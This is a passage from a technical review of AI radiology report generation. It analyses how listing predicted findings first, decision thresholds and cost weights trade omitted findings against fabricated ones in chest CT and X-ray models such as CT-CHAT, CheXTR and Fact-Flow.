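Much of this fall probably comes from the loss of stock phrases. Without the diagnoses, PromptMRG used ten of the most common phrases in the training reports about twice as often. Lee and colleagues' experiments with templates also showed how much a hospital's usual wording raises RadGraph F1. They did not test the report-only version this way, so some of its lead could come from better descriptions of the abnormalities it did mention. The fall also does not always happen. CheXTR's language-model writer had a higher RadGraph F1 than its end-to-end control on MIMIC-CXR (0.265 against 0.239).

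### Fewer omissions or fewer fabrications?

Higher precision does not necessarily mean fewer fabricated findings, because a model that reports many more findings can still fabricate more of them. If $P$ is precision and $R$ is recall, then for every 100 real findings a model omits $100(1-R)$ and fabricates

$$100\,R\,\frac{1-P}{P}$$

CT-CHAT, for example, omitted fewer real findings but fabricated more when it listed its findings first. For every 100 real findings, the number it reported correctly rose from about 15 to 30. Its precision rose from 0.397 to 0.439, which implies that the number of fabricated findings rose from about 23 to 38.

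The same calculation for the other matched comparisons gives these estimates:

| Comparison | Omitted per 100: before | After | Fabricated per 100: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Chest CT* | | | | |
| CT-CHAT | 85 | 70 | 23 | 38 |
| MedGemma 1.5 | 81 | 71 | 23 | 28 |
| Lingshu | 82 | 72 | 14 | 31 |
| Hulu-Med | 67 | 57 | 29 | 32 |
| RadSight | 66 | 59 | 43 | 49 |
| Wang and colleagues' own model | 85 | 61 | 25 | 46 |
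| Lee and colleagues, description first to decisions first | 43 | 29 | 49 | 53 |
| *Chest X-ray* | | | | |
| PromptMRG | 63 | 54 | 49 | 49 |
| MedGemma with Fact-Flow | 79 | 70 | 67 | 69 |

These figures are approximate because the published precision and recall are averages over findings or reports, and RadFact compares statements instead of fixed labels. For the decision-first model, Lee and colleagues' figures for each finding give a closer estimate of 27 omissions and 49 fabrications per 100 real findings, which is close to the 29 and 53 in the table.

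Omissions fell in every row. Fabrications stayed about the same in the two X-ray comparisons and rose in all seven chest CT comparisons. By this count, essentially all of the measured gain came from fewer omissions. The clearest exception is Merlin on abdominal CT, where, by the same calculation, fabrications fell from about 90 to 56 per 100 real findings and omissions rose slightly.

The published figures are insufficient for the same calculation on the report-only version in Lee and colleagues' experiment, but its CRG score of 0.424 gives a range. That version omitted between 44% and 68% of the labeled findings, unless it fabricated more findings than there were real ones. The decision-first version omitted about 27%, so omissions fell substantially here too. It is unclear whether fabrications rose or fell.

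Whether fewer omissions are worth more fabrications depends on the finding and on how easily a doctor can catch each kind of error. For Lingshu, the list of predicted findings prevented about 10 omissions per 100 real findings but added about 17 fabrications. For Hulu-Med, it prevented about as many omissions and added only 3 fabrications.

Some of the extra fabrications may be real findings that the radiologist left out. In one MIMIC-CXR exam, the reference report mentioned the patient's tubes and other devices only as a group. CheXTR named three devices, which Seibold and colleagues' scoring therefore counted as false positives, although CheXOne had described the same three. A model that reports more findings will have this problem more often.

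The label scores also miss some fabrications. In Seibold and colleagues' test, 40% of the reports written by CheXTR's language model described a change since an earlier scan, although the system had received no earlier scan. The predicted findings contained no such comparisons, so the language model had added them.

Even the best of the matched CT models, the decision-first model, writes reports that a radiologist would need to correct substantially. Measured against the CT-RATE labels, its average report contains about 2.5 correct findings and 1.7 fabricated ones, and omits one that the labels include.

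## Is it the list that helps, or how readily the model declares a finding?

In the one experiment that separates the effect of the list from the model's readiness to declare a finding, a yes-or-no list of findings improved chest CT reports only when training also made the model more likely to answer "yes". With the list alone, the model fabricated far fewer findings but omitted more. Reported gains therefore depend heavily on the decision threshold, the predicted probability above which a model declares a finding present.

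### Why a threshold of one half misses rare findings

A model that always gives the more probable answer declares a finding only if its probability is above one half. In *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, Elkan (2001) points out that standard learning methods use this threshold implicitly because they are designed to maximize accuracy.

Rare findings seldom reach the probability at which the model declares a finding. Suppose that a sign on the scan is 20 times as common in patients with a finding as in patients without it. If 25% of all patients have the finding, the sign raises the probability to 87%. If only 2% have it, the same sign raises the probability to 29%, and the model outputs "no".

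Take 1,000 invented scans, for which the model's probabilities are accurate:

| What the scan shows | Scans | Probability of the finding | Patients who have it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear sign | 20 | 80% | 16 |
| Possible sign | 180 | 25% | 45 |
| No sign | 800 | 1% | 8 |

Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.2 adds the 180 scans with a possible sign to those in which the model declares the finding:

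| Threshold | Correct | Fabricated | Omitted | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 16 | 4 | 53 | 0.80 | 0.23 | 0.36 |
| 0.2 | 61 | 139 | 8 | 0.31 | 0.88 | 0.45 |

The model recognises the finding no better than before, yet F1 rises by 0.09. The lower threshold prevents 45 omissions and adds 135 fabrications.

### Weighting the positive answers

Whether that exchange is worthwhile depends on how much worse an omission is than a fabrication. Suppose it is $c$ times as bad, and the finding has a probability of $\eta$. Leaving the finding out has an expected cost of $c\eta$, and declaring it has an expected cost of $1-\eta$. Declaring it is better when

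$$c\,\eta > 1-\eta, \qquad \text{that is, when} \qquad \eta > \frac{1}{1+c}.$$

To put the threshold at $t$, set $1/(1+c) = t$, which gives

$$c = \frac{1-t}{t}.$$

Lee and colleagues build this rule into training by multiplying the loss on each correct "yes" by $c$. If $q$ is the probability that the model gives to "yes", its expected loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(q) = -c\,\eta \log q - (1-\eta)\log(1-q).$$

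Setting the derivative to zero gives the value of $q$ with the lowest loss:

$$q^* = \frac{c\,\eta}{c\,\eta + 1 - \eta}$$

This is above one half exactly when $\eta$ is above $1/(1+c)$. The model still gives the more probable answer, but training has shifted its probabilities.

For a threshold of 0.2, $c$ is 0.8/0.2, or 4. A scan with a 25% chance of showing the finding gets $q^* = 1/(1 + 0.75) = 0.57$, so the answer is "yes", while a scan with a 10% chance gets 0.31 and a "no". In the invented example, if each omission counts four times as much as a fabrication, the lower threshold reduces the weighted error total from 216 to 171.

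Lee and colleagues set each finding's weight by using the threshold that maximised F1 on predictions for training patients, rather than by judging harm. The weights ranged from 1.18 for pleural effusion (threshold 0.46) to 5.40 for pericardial effusion, which is fluid around the heart (threshold 0.16).

Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014), in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, proved a result that helps explain this range. If the probabilities are accurate, the threshold that maximises F1 is half the best F1 the classifier can reach. F1 is twice the number of correct findings, divided by the number declared plus the number that are real. Declaring the finding in one more scan, with probability $s$, adds $2s$ to the numerator on average and 1 to the denominator, so F1 rises only if $s$ is more than half the current F1.

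Maximising F1 sets the lowest thresholds for the findings that a model recognises worst. Before Lee and colleagues added the weighted list, their model had an F1 of 0.818 for pleural effusion and 0.369 for pericardial effusion. At the extreme, a classifier that cannot distinguish patients who have a finding from those who don't gets its best F1 by declaring the finding in everyone.

### Adjusting for how rare a finding is

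Fact-Flow addresses the same imbalance with a method called logit adjustment. A logit is the score that a classifier computes before converting it into a probability, and it corresponds to the logarithm of the odds. If a share $p$ of the training reports mention a finding, Yang and colleagues change its logit $z$ during training to

$$\tilde z = z + \log\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

For a rare finding, the added term is a large negative number. Training fits the adjusted score $\tilde z$ to the labels, so $z$ rises to offset the added term. Ideally, $z$ equals the log-odds of the finding for this patient minus the log-odds for the average patient. If the classifier then uses $z$ without the adjustment and keeps the usual cut-off of one half, it declares the finding whenever this patient's probability is above $p$.

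This has the same effect as the cost rule with $c = (1-p)/p$. A finding in 5% of reports gets a threshold of 0.05 and an implied weight of 19. The rarest label that Fact-Flow could keep in the tuberculosis data appears in 2.7% of reports, so its implied weight is about 36.

Such weights suit a measure that gives recall and specificity equal importance. Menon, Narasimhan and colleagues (2013), in *On the Statistical Consistency of Algorithms for Binary Classification under Class Imbalance*, showed that under mild conditions, both moving the threshold and balancing the training loss approach the best possible average of recall and specificity. Among 1,000 patients of whom 50 have a finding, one omission lowers recall by two percentage points, and it takes 19 fabrications to lower specificity by the same amount.

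Yang and colleagues expect the adjustment to improve both precision and recall for rare labels, but they report no results for Fact-Flow without it. Their tuberculosis classifier still has a much lower macro-F1 (0.52) than micro-F1 (0.73), which suggests it is weaker on the less common labels.

### Four versions of one CT model

Lee and colleagues tested the list and the weights separately. They started from a model that already wrote a structured description of the findings before each report, and trained four versions of it for 649 more steps on identical data in the same order. Two versions answered the 18 yes-or-no questions first, and two did not. One version in each pair used the weights. In the weighted version without the list, the weights applied to the names of positive findings in the description.

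The last two columns of the table estimate errors per 100 real findings from the average precision and recall.

| Version | Macro-F1 | Precision | Recall | Omitted | Fabricated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.542 | 0.524 | 0.594 | 41 | 54 |
| Weights alone | 0.539 | 0.504 | 0.604 | 40 | 59 |
| List alone | 0.505 | 0.680 | 0.435 | 57 | 20 |
| Both | 0.592 | 0.556 | 0.664 | 34 | 53 |

The weights alone had no detectable effect on macro-F1. The list alone reduced fabrications by more than half but caused many more omissions. With both, omissions fell below the starting level and fabrications stayed about the same. Using both raised macro-F1 by 0.051 over the version with neither (95% interval 0.041 to 0.061).

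The list alone has the lowest macro-F1 but makes the fewest errors in total, about 77 per 100 real findings compared with 87 for the combination. On these estimates, the combination is better only if an omission is at least 1.4 times as harmful as a fabrication.

The weights mainly made the model answer "yes" at lower probabilities, and did little to improve its ability to tell patients with a finding from those without it. At the default cut-off, macro-F1 was 0.508 without the weights and 0.609 with them. When Lee and colleagues used the best threshold for each finding, fitted on other patients, the scores were 0.610 and 0.614. Hiatal hernia was an exception, because the model also ranked patients less accurately without the weights.

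Refitting the thresholds changed the answers' scores but left the reports unchanged. Lee and colleagues did not have the unweighted model write reports from answers chosen at the lower thresholds, a test that would show whether the weights have to be part of training. Elkan recommends training a classifier normally and weighting the different kinds of error afterwards, when its probabilities are turned into decisions. Lee and colleagues weight the errors during training so that the decoder writes each report after answers that already reflect the threshold.

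A list does not always make a model more cautious. Wang and colleagues' five medical models, which listed only positive findings, all had higher recall with the list than without it. But Wang and colleagues compared them with models that wrote only a report, whereas all four of Lee and colleagues' versions wrote a description of the findings first. The four-way experiment therefore compares ways of predicting findings first, not findings-first with end-to-end generation. Lee and colleagues also trained the model on the new list for only 649 steps, and longer training might have changed the result for the list alone.

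The threshold does not explain everything either. Lee and colleagues also compared the reports of the full-scale description-first and decision-first models with a visual readout that declared each finding as often as the reports did. The description-first model's readout scored 0.055 higher than its reports, so those reports often named findings in the wrong patients. For the decision-first model, which has the weighted list, the difference was only 0.001. That model declared findings more readily, but it also used its image features better to decide which patients had them.

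### The same evidence under different decision rules

A second 2026 experiment shows how far the decision rule alone can move the scores. In *From Sampled Evidence to Radiology Reports*, Zhao, Tang and colleagues (2026) had 13 configurations of report generators each write 32 reports for every chest X-ray. They kept these reports fixed and varied the rule for turning them into one set of CheXbert labels. They chose the settings on separate development images and tested them on 1,432 images from MIMIC-CXR and 446 from IU-Xray.

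The simplest rule is to declare a finding if enough of the 32 reports mention it. For Qwen2.5-VL on MIMIC-CXR, a majority vote, which needs 17 reports, gave a macro-F1 of 0.364. Requiring only three reports raised it to 0.421. Recall rose from 0.334 to 0.589, while precision fell from 0.528 to 0.331. Micro-F1 was highest when 10 reports were required.

Choosing the vote threshold for macro-F1 instead of using a majority raised macro-F1 on MIMIC-CXR by an average of 0.064 across the 13 configurations. CheXTR with its language-model writer beat its end-to-end control by less than that, 0.051, so some of its lead could come from its low threshold of 25%. Its 0.066 lead in micro-F1 is harder to explain this way, because choosing the vote threshold for micro-F1 raised that score by only 0.025 on average.

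Zhao and colleagues then estimated a probability for each finding from the sampled reports and an image classifier. They compared two rules for choosing findings from these probabilities, both designed to favour macro-F1. The restricted rule allowed only combinations of findings that appeared in one of the 32 reports, while the free rule treated each finding separately.

| | MIMIC-CXR | IU-Xray |
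|---|---|---|
| Positive labels per image, restricted rule | 2.03 | 1.13 |
| Positive labels per image, free rule | 2.65 | 9.82 |
| Share of the added labels that were correct | 10% to 28% | 3.1% to 8.8% |
| Change in macro-F1 | +0.018 | +0.044 |
| Change in micro-F1 | −0.027 | −0.221 |

On IU-Xray, the free rule marked almost 10 of the 14 labels positive in a typical image. Over 90% of the additions were wrong, but macro-F1 still rose. For one configuration, based on LLaVA-1.5, it went from 0.052 to 0.135 as the number of positive labels per image increased from 1.0 to 12.7. Marking all 14 labels positive in every image would have scored 0.121.

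On average, the free rule declared edema (fluid in the lungs) in 99% of the IU-Xray images and "No Finding" in 84%, so most images received two contradictory labels. Only 1.3% of the training reports mentioned edema.

The cause was thresholds close to zero. In every configuration, between one and eleven of the 14 were below one in a hundred million. The method sets each threshold to half of an estimated F1, as Lipton and colleagues' result suggests, but it estimates that F1 from the reports that the restricted rule selects. If none of those reports mentions a fracture, the estimated F1 for fractures is zero, and so is the threshold. But Lipton and colleagues' result uses the best F1 the classifier could achieve, which may be much higher.

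This is an extreme failure on a small dataset with 192 development images. If edema was as rare there as in the training data, about two of those images showed it. But most of the added labels were also wrong on MIMIC-CXR, where the thresholds did not collapse. When Zhao and colleagues designed the free rule for micro-F1 instead, it added far fewer findings, and on both datasets roughly 30% to 40% of the additions were correct.

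The same predicted probabilities can produce a list with few fabrications or one with few omissions, depending on the threshold for declaring a finding, so a gain in F1 is hard to interpret without the threshold, or at least the precision and recall. A fair comparison would have both systems declare the same number of findings, or would show their precision and recall over a range of thresholds. Most comparisons between findings-first and end-to-end generation do neither, so part of the reduction in omissions may come from simply declaring more findings.

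### Who should set the threshold?

Developers currently set the threshold, usually to maximise a score. Lee and colleagues tuned it for F1, as did Zhao and colleagues, while Yang and colleagues adjusted it for rarity. None of them used a judgement of clinical harm. Lipton and colleagues warn that F1 is a problematic measure when false positives and false negatives are both serious, as in classifying tumours as benign or malignant. They also show that a threshold tuned for F1 depends on the other patients in the batch, so a scan with a 10% probability of a finding could count as positive in one batch and negative in another.

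The cost rule offers a better basis because $c$ can represent the relative harm of the two errors. Elkan allows costs to include the severity of an illness. If radiologists judged missing a pneumothorax to be nine times as harmful as wrongly reporting one, the threshold would be 0.1. If they judged the two errors equally harmful for a small hiatal hernia, the threshold would be 0.5. Lee and colleagues' weight for hiatal hernia, 4.88, gives a threshold of 0.17.

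The radiologists and referring doctors who deal with the consequences are best placed to make these judgements. They would need to consider how quickly a missed finding could harm the patient, whether treatment would help, and what tests or procedures a false finding would trigger. The answer also depends on how the hospital uses the draft. If a radiologist checks every statement against the image, a fabrication may take only a few seconds to correct, but an omission leaves no statement to check. If another doctor acts on the draft before that review, a fabrication could lead to unnecessary treatment.

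Developers still have to make sure the probabilities are accurate at each hospital, since a threshold of 0.1 is meaningless otherwise. In Zhao and colleagues' training data, 18% of MIMIC-CXR reports mentioned a pleural effusion, but only 3% of IU-Xray reports did. Elkan gives a formula for correcting a probability when a finding becomes more or less common but looks the same on the image. By that formula, a scan with a 50% chance of showing an effusion in the MIMIC-CXR population would have a 12% chance in the IU-Xray population.

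A hospital can easily make such corrections if a separate classifier supplies the list, as in Fact-Flow. In Lee and colleagues' model, the weights are part of the training, so a hospital would have to retrain the model or override its answers as it generates them.

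## Does the report follow the predicted findings when they are wrong or incomplete?

Reports usually follow the predicted findings closely, including the false ones, and giving the model that writes the report access to the image does not reliably prevent this. When the predicted findings lack a detail, such as the side of an effusion, the model has to leave it out, get it from the image or make it up.

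### Changing one answer at a time

A report might agree with a model's yes-or-no answers only because both depend on the same scan. Lee and colleagues tested whether the answers themselves determine the text by changing one answer at a time in their decision-first CT model, keeping the scan the same, and letting the model continue from the altered answers.

| Answer before the report | Reports that state the finding |
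|---|---|
| The model's own "yes" | 97% |
| "No" changed to "yes" | 92% |
| "Yes" changed to "no" | 5.4% |

An imposed "yes" had nearly as much effect as one the model had chosen, even when the reference labels showed that it was false.

A single wrong answer can lead the model to write a specific and plausible false statement. For one scan without nodules, the model had correctly answered "no" and reported that there were none. After the researchers changed only that answer to "yes", it wrote, "There are millimetric nonspecific nodules in both lungs." The model added the size and location, using a stock phrase from the hospital's reports.

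An edit can also remove one finding without removing a related one. For another scan, the model had reported calcified plaques in the aorta and a coronary artery. When the researchers changed the answer for arterial calcification to "no", the new report no longer mentioned the aorta but still described calcified coronary arteries, which a separate question covers.

The model's training probably explains why it follows the answers so closely. Lee and colleagues trained it on correct answers followed by the matching report, so the answers almost never contradicted the report. Checking an answer against the scan before writing would not have lowered the training loss.

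This would let a radiologist who noticed a wrong answer correct it and have the model rewrite the report. But the correction would specify only whether the finding was present, so the radiologist would still have to check its size and side in the new text.

Lee and colleagues also checked that the reports depend on the scan. They blacked out one sixth of the slices at a time and counted how often a correctly reported finding disappeared from the report. Hiatal hernia disappeared from 44.2% of reports when they blacked out the second-lowest sixth, but from none when they ran the intact scan a second time. Cardiomegaly disappeared from 39.5% when they blacked out the next sixth up, compared with 0.4% on the second run. In their printed example, the hernia answer changed from "yes" to "no" and the report no longer mentioned a hernia. Poor image information can therefore change an answer, and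 the error then carries over into the text.

### Writers that depart from the list

A report written from a fixed template follows the predicted findings most strictly. CheXTR's template cannot add an abnormality that is missing from the predictions, but it also repeats every false finding they contain.

CheXTR's language-model writer, which does not receive the image either, follows the predicted findings almost as closely. Seibold and colleagues state that 99.7% of the predicted findings appear in a line that the report cites, but their conclusion describes the figure as the share of stated findings that trace back to a predicted region, which is a different measure. By either measure, the list and the text agree closely on which findings are present. The writer still adds some details of its own, such as changes since an earlier scan that it never received.

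Zhao and colleagues tested a report-writing model that departed from its list more often. The model, Qwen3-VL-8B fine-tuned for the task, received each X-ray and a list of findings they had derived from 32 sampled reports. They made the lists with the restricted and free rules, each designed for either macro-F1 or micro-F1, and compared the lists with the finished reports on 1,432 MIMIC-CXR images.

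| Rule for the list | Listed findings kept | True findings dropped | False findings dropped | True findings added | False findings added | Micro-F1: list | Micro-F1: report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free, for macro-F1 | 80% | 215 | 488 | 20 | 47 | 0.631 | 0.633 |
| Restricted, for macro-F1 | 89% | 117 | 173 | 26 | 59 | 0.647 | 0.637 |
| Free, for micro-F1 | 90% | 135 | 159 | 25 | 62 | 0.666 | 0.651 |
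| Restricted, for micro-F1 | 92% | 113 | 97 | 28 | 66 | 0.668 | 0.651 |

The free rule for macro-F1 adds many doubtful findings, and when it was used, the writer removed more than twice as many false findings as true ones. The published scores and counts imply that the lists contained about 1,900 true findings and at most about 1,900 false ones. The writer therefore removed a larger share of the false findings (at least 25%) than of the true ones (about 11%).

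Even so, micro-F1 rose by only 0.002, and macro-F1 fell from 0.503 to 0.494. With the other three lists, which contained fewer doubtful findings, the writer's changes lowered both scores. With the most cautious list, the writer dropped more true findings than false ones.

It is also unclear how much of the correction came from using the X-ray. Zhao and colleagues tried a second method that finds a training report matching the list instead of writing a new one. Given the same doubtful lists, this method dropped 381 false findings and 206 true ones, fairly similar to the first method's result. Real reports rarely contain some of the combinations of findings on these lists, so a method that reuses or imitates real reports will drop some false findings without using the image.

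Most of the findings requested for IU-Xray were false. The writer included only 35% of the findings on the free rule's macro-F1 lists, dropping 2,448 false findings and 345 true ones. It also added 220 false findings that were not on the lists. Micro-F1 fell from 0.179 to 0.081, even though most of the dropped findings were false.

Lee and colleagues' model followed false answers much more consistently than Zhao and colleagues' model did. This may be because Lee and colleagues changed only one answer in an otherwise plausible list, whereas many of Zhao and colleagues' lists were implausible as a whole. The models, training and types of scan also differed, so these two experiments cannot establish the reason.

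### What wrong findings cost

To measure how much accuracy a system loses because its predicted findings are wrong, researchers give the report-writing model the findings from the reference report instead, called oracle labels, and score the new report. The last column of the table shows what fraction of the gap between the original score and a perfect score of 1 the correct findings close.

| System | Measure | Predicted findings | Correct findings | Shortfall removed |
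|---|---|---|---|---|
| Description-first CT model | Macro-F1 | 0.540 | 0.959 | 91% |
| CheXTR, language-model writer | Micro-F1 | 0.606 | 0.825 | 56% |
| Fact-Flow with Qwen2.5-VL | RadFact F1 | 0.283 | 0.442 | 22% |

The CT result comes from Lee and colleagues' model that writes a structured description first, not from the decision-first model. They corrected the description by deleting entries for findings that were not present, keeping the correct entries and adding a stock entry for each finding it had missed. The model then wrote a new report from the corrected description. The new report's score was close to 1, so nearly all the model's errors on these 18 findings came from the description rather than from turning it into prose.

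The other two systems improved less, partly because of how the researchers scored them. The CT test measures only the 18 findings that Lee and colleagues supplied, and RadBERT both produced the labels and scored the reports. For CheXTR, Claude extracted the correct findings but CheXbert scored the reports, and the two models can extract different findings from the same sentence.

Fact-Flow's score covers whole statements, including details that its seven tuberculosis labels cannot express. For example, one reference report that Yang and colleagues print includes positive laboratory test results for the tuberculosis bacterium, which no writer could infer from a list of visible findings.

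Oracle tests are also biased towards high scores, because researchers take the supplied findings from the same report they use for scoring. If the radiologist overlooked a finding, the "correct" list omits it too, and the draft is not penalised for leaving it out.

Still, the CheXTR result shows that improvement is most likely to come from predicting the findings more accurately. Replacing the predicted findings with correct ones raised micro-F1 by 0.219, while replacing the language-model writer with a template raised it by 0.020.

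### Wrong labels during training

Wrong labels can also harm a system during training. In *CliQ-RRG*, Raghaw, Dar and colleagues (2026) measured this in a system that turns chest X-rays into yes-or-no questions and answers with a short summary. The system learns similar internal representations for X-rays and reports whose disease labels match, and different ones for those whose labels differ. A wrong label can therefore teach it to match an X-ray showing an effusion with reports that describe clear lungs.

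The researchers deliberately corrupted up to 30% of the labels they used for this matching and kept everything else the same.

| Labels corrupted | F1 of the disease classifier | BLEU-4 of the intermediate report | RadGraph F1 of the final answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.505 | 0.283 | 0.325 |
| 10% | 0.481 | 0.271 | 0.314 |
| 20% | 0.446 | 0.252 | 0.291 |
| 30% | 0.402 | 0.221 | 0.256 |

RadGraph F1 fell faster as more labels were corrupted. The first 10% of corrupted labels lowered it by 0.011, the next 10% by 0.023 and the last 10% by 0.035.

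This experiment does not show whether a writer repeats a false finding, because the researchers corrupted the training labels, not the list the writer receives for a new patient. However, a false finding could still affect the report in two ways. The decoder uses the classifier's predictions when it writes the intermediate report, and the system also uses them to look up medical facts in a database. A false label for an enlarged heart could therefore bring in facts about a condition the patient does not have.

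### What a short list leaves out

A report can be wrong even when the list of predicted findings is completely correct, because a list of 14 or 18 finding names doesn't include the side, size or severity of each finding, so the model writing the report has to supply them.

Lee and colleagues' model generates a region for each finding in its structured description, but its yes-or-no answers cover only whether the finding is present. This may be one reason its reports described so many one-sided findings as being on both sides. Lee and colleagues suggest adding explicit decisions about location and extent.

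Yang and colleagues tested how much the X-ray helps a model write the report when the list of findings has little detail. They compared Fact-Flow with and without the X-ray, using predicted and correct labels.

| Labels | RadFact F1, labels alone | RadFact F1, labels and image |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted | 0.212 | 0.283 |
| Correct | 0.375 | 0.442 |

Adding the image raised F1 by about 0.07 with both predicted and correct labels. The similar gains suggest that the writer mostly used the image for details the labels lack, such as location, rather than to catch wrong labels. Otherwise, the image should have helped more with the predicted labels, which contain more mistakes. The difference between the two gains is hard to measure precisely with only 160 test images. But correct labels without the image scored higher than predicted labels with it, so the image did not make up for the wrong labels.

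CheXTR instead puts the details in the list. To see which details matter, Seibold and colleagues retrained its language-model writer with one kind of information removed at a time. They used a version of the writer that was trained partly on predicted findings and also received alternative names for each finding.

| Information the writer receives | Correct findings: micro-F1 | GREEN | RadGraph F1 | Predicted findings: micro-F1 | GREEN | RadGraph F1 |
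|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 0.823 | 0.466 | 0.387 | 0.623 | 0.305 | 0.266 |
| No location | 0.826 | 0.418 | 0.358 | 0.623 | 0.294 | 0.259 |
| No certainty or severity | 0.814 | 0.436 | 0.374 | 0.622 | 0.304 | 0.266 |
| No confidence score | 0.821 | 0.464 | 0.385 | 0.624 | 0.305 | 0.268 |

Removing the location barely changed micro-F1, because CheXbert's labels do not record location. GREEN, which counts location errors, fell by 0.048 with correct findings but only 0.011 with predicted ones. Removing certainty and severity lowered GREEN by 0.030 with correct findings and 0.001 with predicted ones.

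A likely explanation is that details help only when the finding is right. Giving a location for an effusion that the patient does not have earns no credit. Better detail in the list should therefore help more as the predictor improves.

The predicted details are also less reliable than the names of the findings. CheXTR's findings had a micro-F1 of 0.488 when only the name had to be correct, but 0.328 when the presence and the exact set of regions had to match too. The second test is strict, since there are 187 regions and a near miss counts as an error.

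CheXTR's locations did better on a looser test, which checked whether its region contained the centre of the radiologists' box. On VinDr-CXR, this was true for 96% of the findings it named. Its main weakness there was that it named only 39% of the boxed findings. The regions can usually direct a doctor to the right part of the image, but they do not outline the abnormality.

CheXTR's list also has no field for size, so a language model may invent a measurement. A later check may be able to remove it, but cannot recover the true measurement from the list.

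### Longer lists and ready-made phrases

A short list also leaves out whole findings, such as the fatty liver in Lee and colleagues' example. A longer list helps only if the predictor can recognise the added findings.

CheXTR has 5,264 finding names. In the test reports, it recognised only 5.3% of the findings whose names were mentioned fewer than 1,000 times in the training reports, compared with 3.6% for the end-to-end control and 2.6% for an ordinary classifier. Longer training raised CheXTR's figure only from 4.7% to 5.3%, a difference well within the margin of error.

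The training set has 172,820 frontal images, so 1,000 mentions correspond to fewer than 0.6% of them. Many important findings could fall below that level. The report omits a rare finding whether the vocabulary lacks it or the predictor fails to recognise it, so the cause makes no difference to a doctor reading the report. A larger vocabulary removes the first cause but not the second, which is harder to fix.

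Park, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *RA-RRG*, avoid a fixed list of names by using short phrases from real reports. Their system drafts a report in four steps:

1. A language model extracts the important phrases from the training reports in advance and leaves out comparisons with earlier scans. This produces 243,064 different phrases.
2. For a new X-ray, a retriever makes 50 predictions, each with a probability that it describes something worth reporting.
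3. The system keeps the predictions with a probability above 40% and finds the closest stored phrase for each.
4. GPT-4o, a general-purpose language model, combines the phrases into a report without seeing the X-ray.

A phrase can include the side and severity of a finding, which a label alone lacks. The system had a micro-F1 of 0.585 on a MIMIC-CXR test with one image per report. M4CXR, the highest-scoring end-to-end model in the comparison, had 0.581.

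When the retriever selects a wrong phrase, the report can repeat its wrong details. Suppose it selects "small left pleural effusion" for the invented patient, whose effusion is on the right. The phrase is complete and plausible, and GPT-4o has no image to compare it with, so the report will probably put the effusion on the left. Such mistakes seem easy to make, because two phrases that differ only in "left" and "right" are likely to have similar numerical representations.

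Using short phrases limits the errors, because a wrongly chosen phrase will usually add only one false finding. Park and colleagues point out that older systems retrieved whole sentences or reports, which could contain several unrelated findings, some of which contradicted the image.

### Can the writer catch mistakes in the list?

One proposed fix is to give the writer the predictor's confidence in each finding, so that it can leave out or hedge the doubtful ones. In Seibold and colleagues' test, this had almost no effect. With predicted findings, removing the confidence scores changed micro-F1 from 0.623 to 0.624 and left GREEN at 0.305. Adding the alternative names also made little difference, raising micro-F1 from 0.621 to 0.623.

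In the main version of CheXTR, the writer could hardly learn to use the confidence scores. The lists of findings it was trained on contained only findings from the reference report, each with a score sampled from the predictor's scores on correct findings, so a low score never indicated a false finding during training.

This does not explain the failure in the version trained partly on predicted findings, where low scores could have been informative. In that version, the decision threshold already excluded the least likely findings, which may have used most of the information in the scores. Confidence scores could still help a radiologist decide which statements to check first, but F1 does not measure that benefit.

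Training the report-writing model on imperfect lists of findings improved its reports slightly on two of three measures. When Seibold and colleagues added predicted findings to the training data, micro-F1 rose from 0.606 to 0.621 and macro-F1 from 0.403 to 0.416, but GREEN fell from 0.320 to 0.308. The gain in micro-F1 closed only about 7% of the gap between reports written from predicted findings and those written from correct findings.

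After the extra training, the language model scored slightly below the template's 0.626. The template only states what is on the list, so the training may have taught the model to convey the list more accurately instead of correcting it. The model had no image, so it could spot a false finding only from a low confidence score or an unlikely combination of findings.

Seibold and colleagues decided against this training for their main system because it makes the writer dependent on the mistakes of one predictor. If they later improved the predictor, they might also have to retrain the writer. Dalla Serra and colleagues' method of hiding some of the findings during training avoids that dependence, but it prepares the writer for missing findings, not false ones.

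Giving the report-writing model the image as well as the findings seems to help most with missing details. The image helped Fact-Flow's model about as much when the labels were correct as when they were predicted, and Lee and colleagues' model repeated false answers imposed on it even though it had the whole scan. Zhao and colleagues' model dropped some false findings, but it also lost many true ones.

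Lee and colleagues' model and Fact-Flow's writer had the image but learned from correct lists, so their training did not reward them for checking the list against the image. CheXTR's writer was retrained on imperfect lists but had no image to check them against. A more promising experiment would train a writer with both the image and a list that contains known mistakes, then count the true and false findings it removes.

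Such a writer might override a radiologist's manual corrections to the list. To prevent this, the system would need to mark the findings that the radiologist had confirmed or ruled out, and training would have to teach the writer to treat those as settled.

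## Can the same gain be had without an explicit list of findings?

Part of the gain is possible without an explicit list. Researchers have trained a chest CT model to omit fewer findings without listing them first, although they used lists of findings to create its training reports. Most other alternatives to predicting the findings first also depend on findings labels at some stage, and none has clearly outperformed it on chest CT. But some of them correct errors that a list doesn't, such as invented comparisons and wrong measurements.

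### The scores on CT-RATE

Lee and colleagues collected the macro-F1 scores that other systems had reached on the 18 CT-RATE findings and set them beside their own.

| Method | What selects the findings | Training scans | Test scans | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End-to-end control | The decoder, as it writes | CT-RATE | 3,002 | 0.393 |
| AbSteering | Preference training, with abnormalities written first | CT-RATE | 3,039 | 0.477 |
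| NV-Reason-CT | Written reasoning, trained with rewards | CT-RATE and two other collections | 3,002 | 0.592 |
| DCP-PD | A separate classifier that guides the writer | CT-RATE | 3,039 | 0.603 |
| Report retrieval | A classifier that picks real reports | CT-RATE | 3,002 | 0.618 |
| Decision-first | Yes-or-no answers before the report | CT-RATE | 3,002 | 0.628 |

AbSteering uses preference training, which trains a model on pairs of outputs to make the better one more probable relative to the worse one. Its base model, InternVL3-8B, scored 0.389 after ordinary training on CT-RATE reports, so AbSteering added 0.088. Preference training may explain only part of that gain, because AbSteering also makes the model write the abnormalities first.

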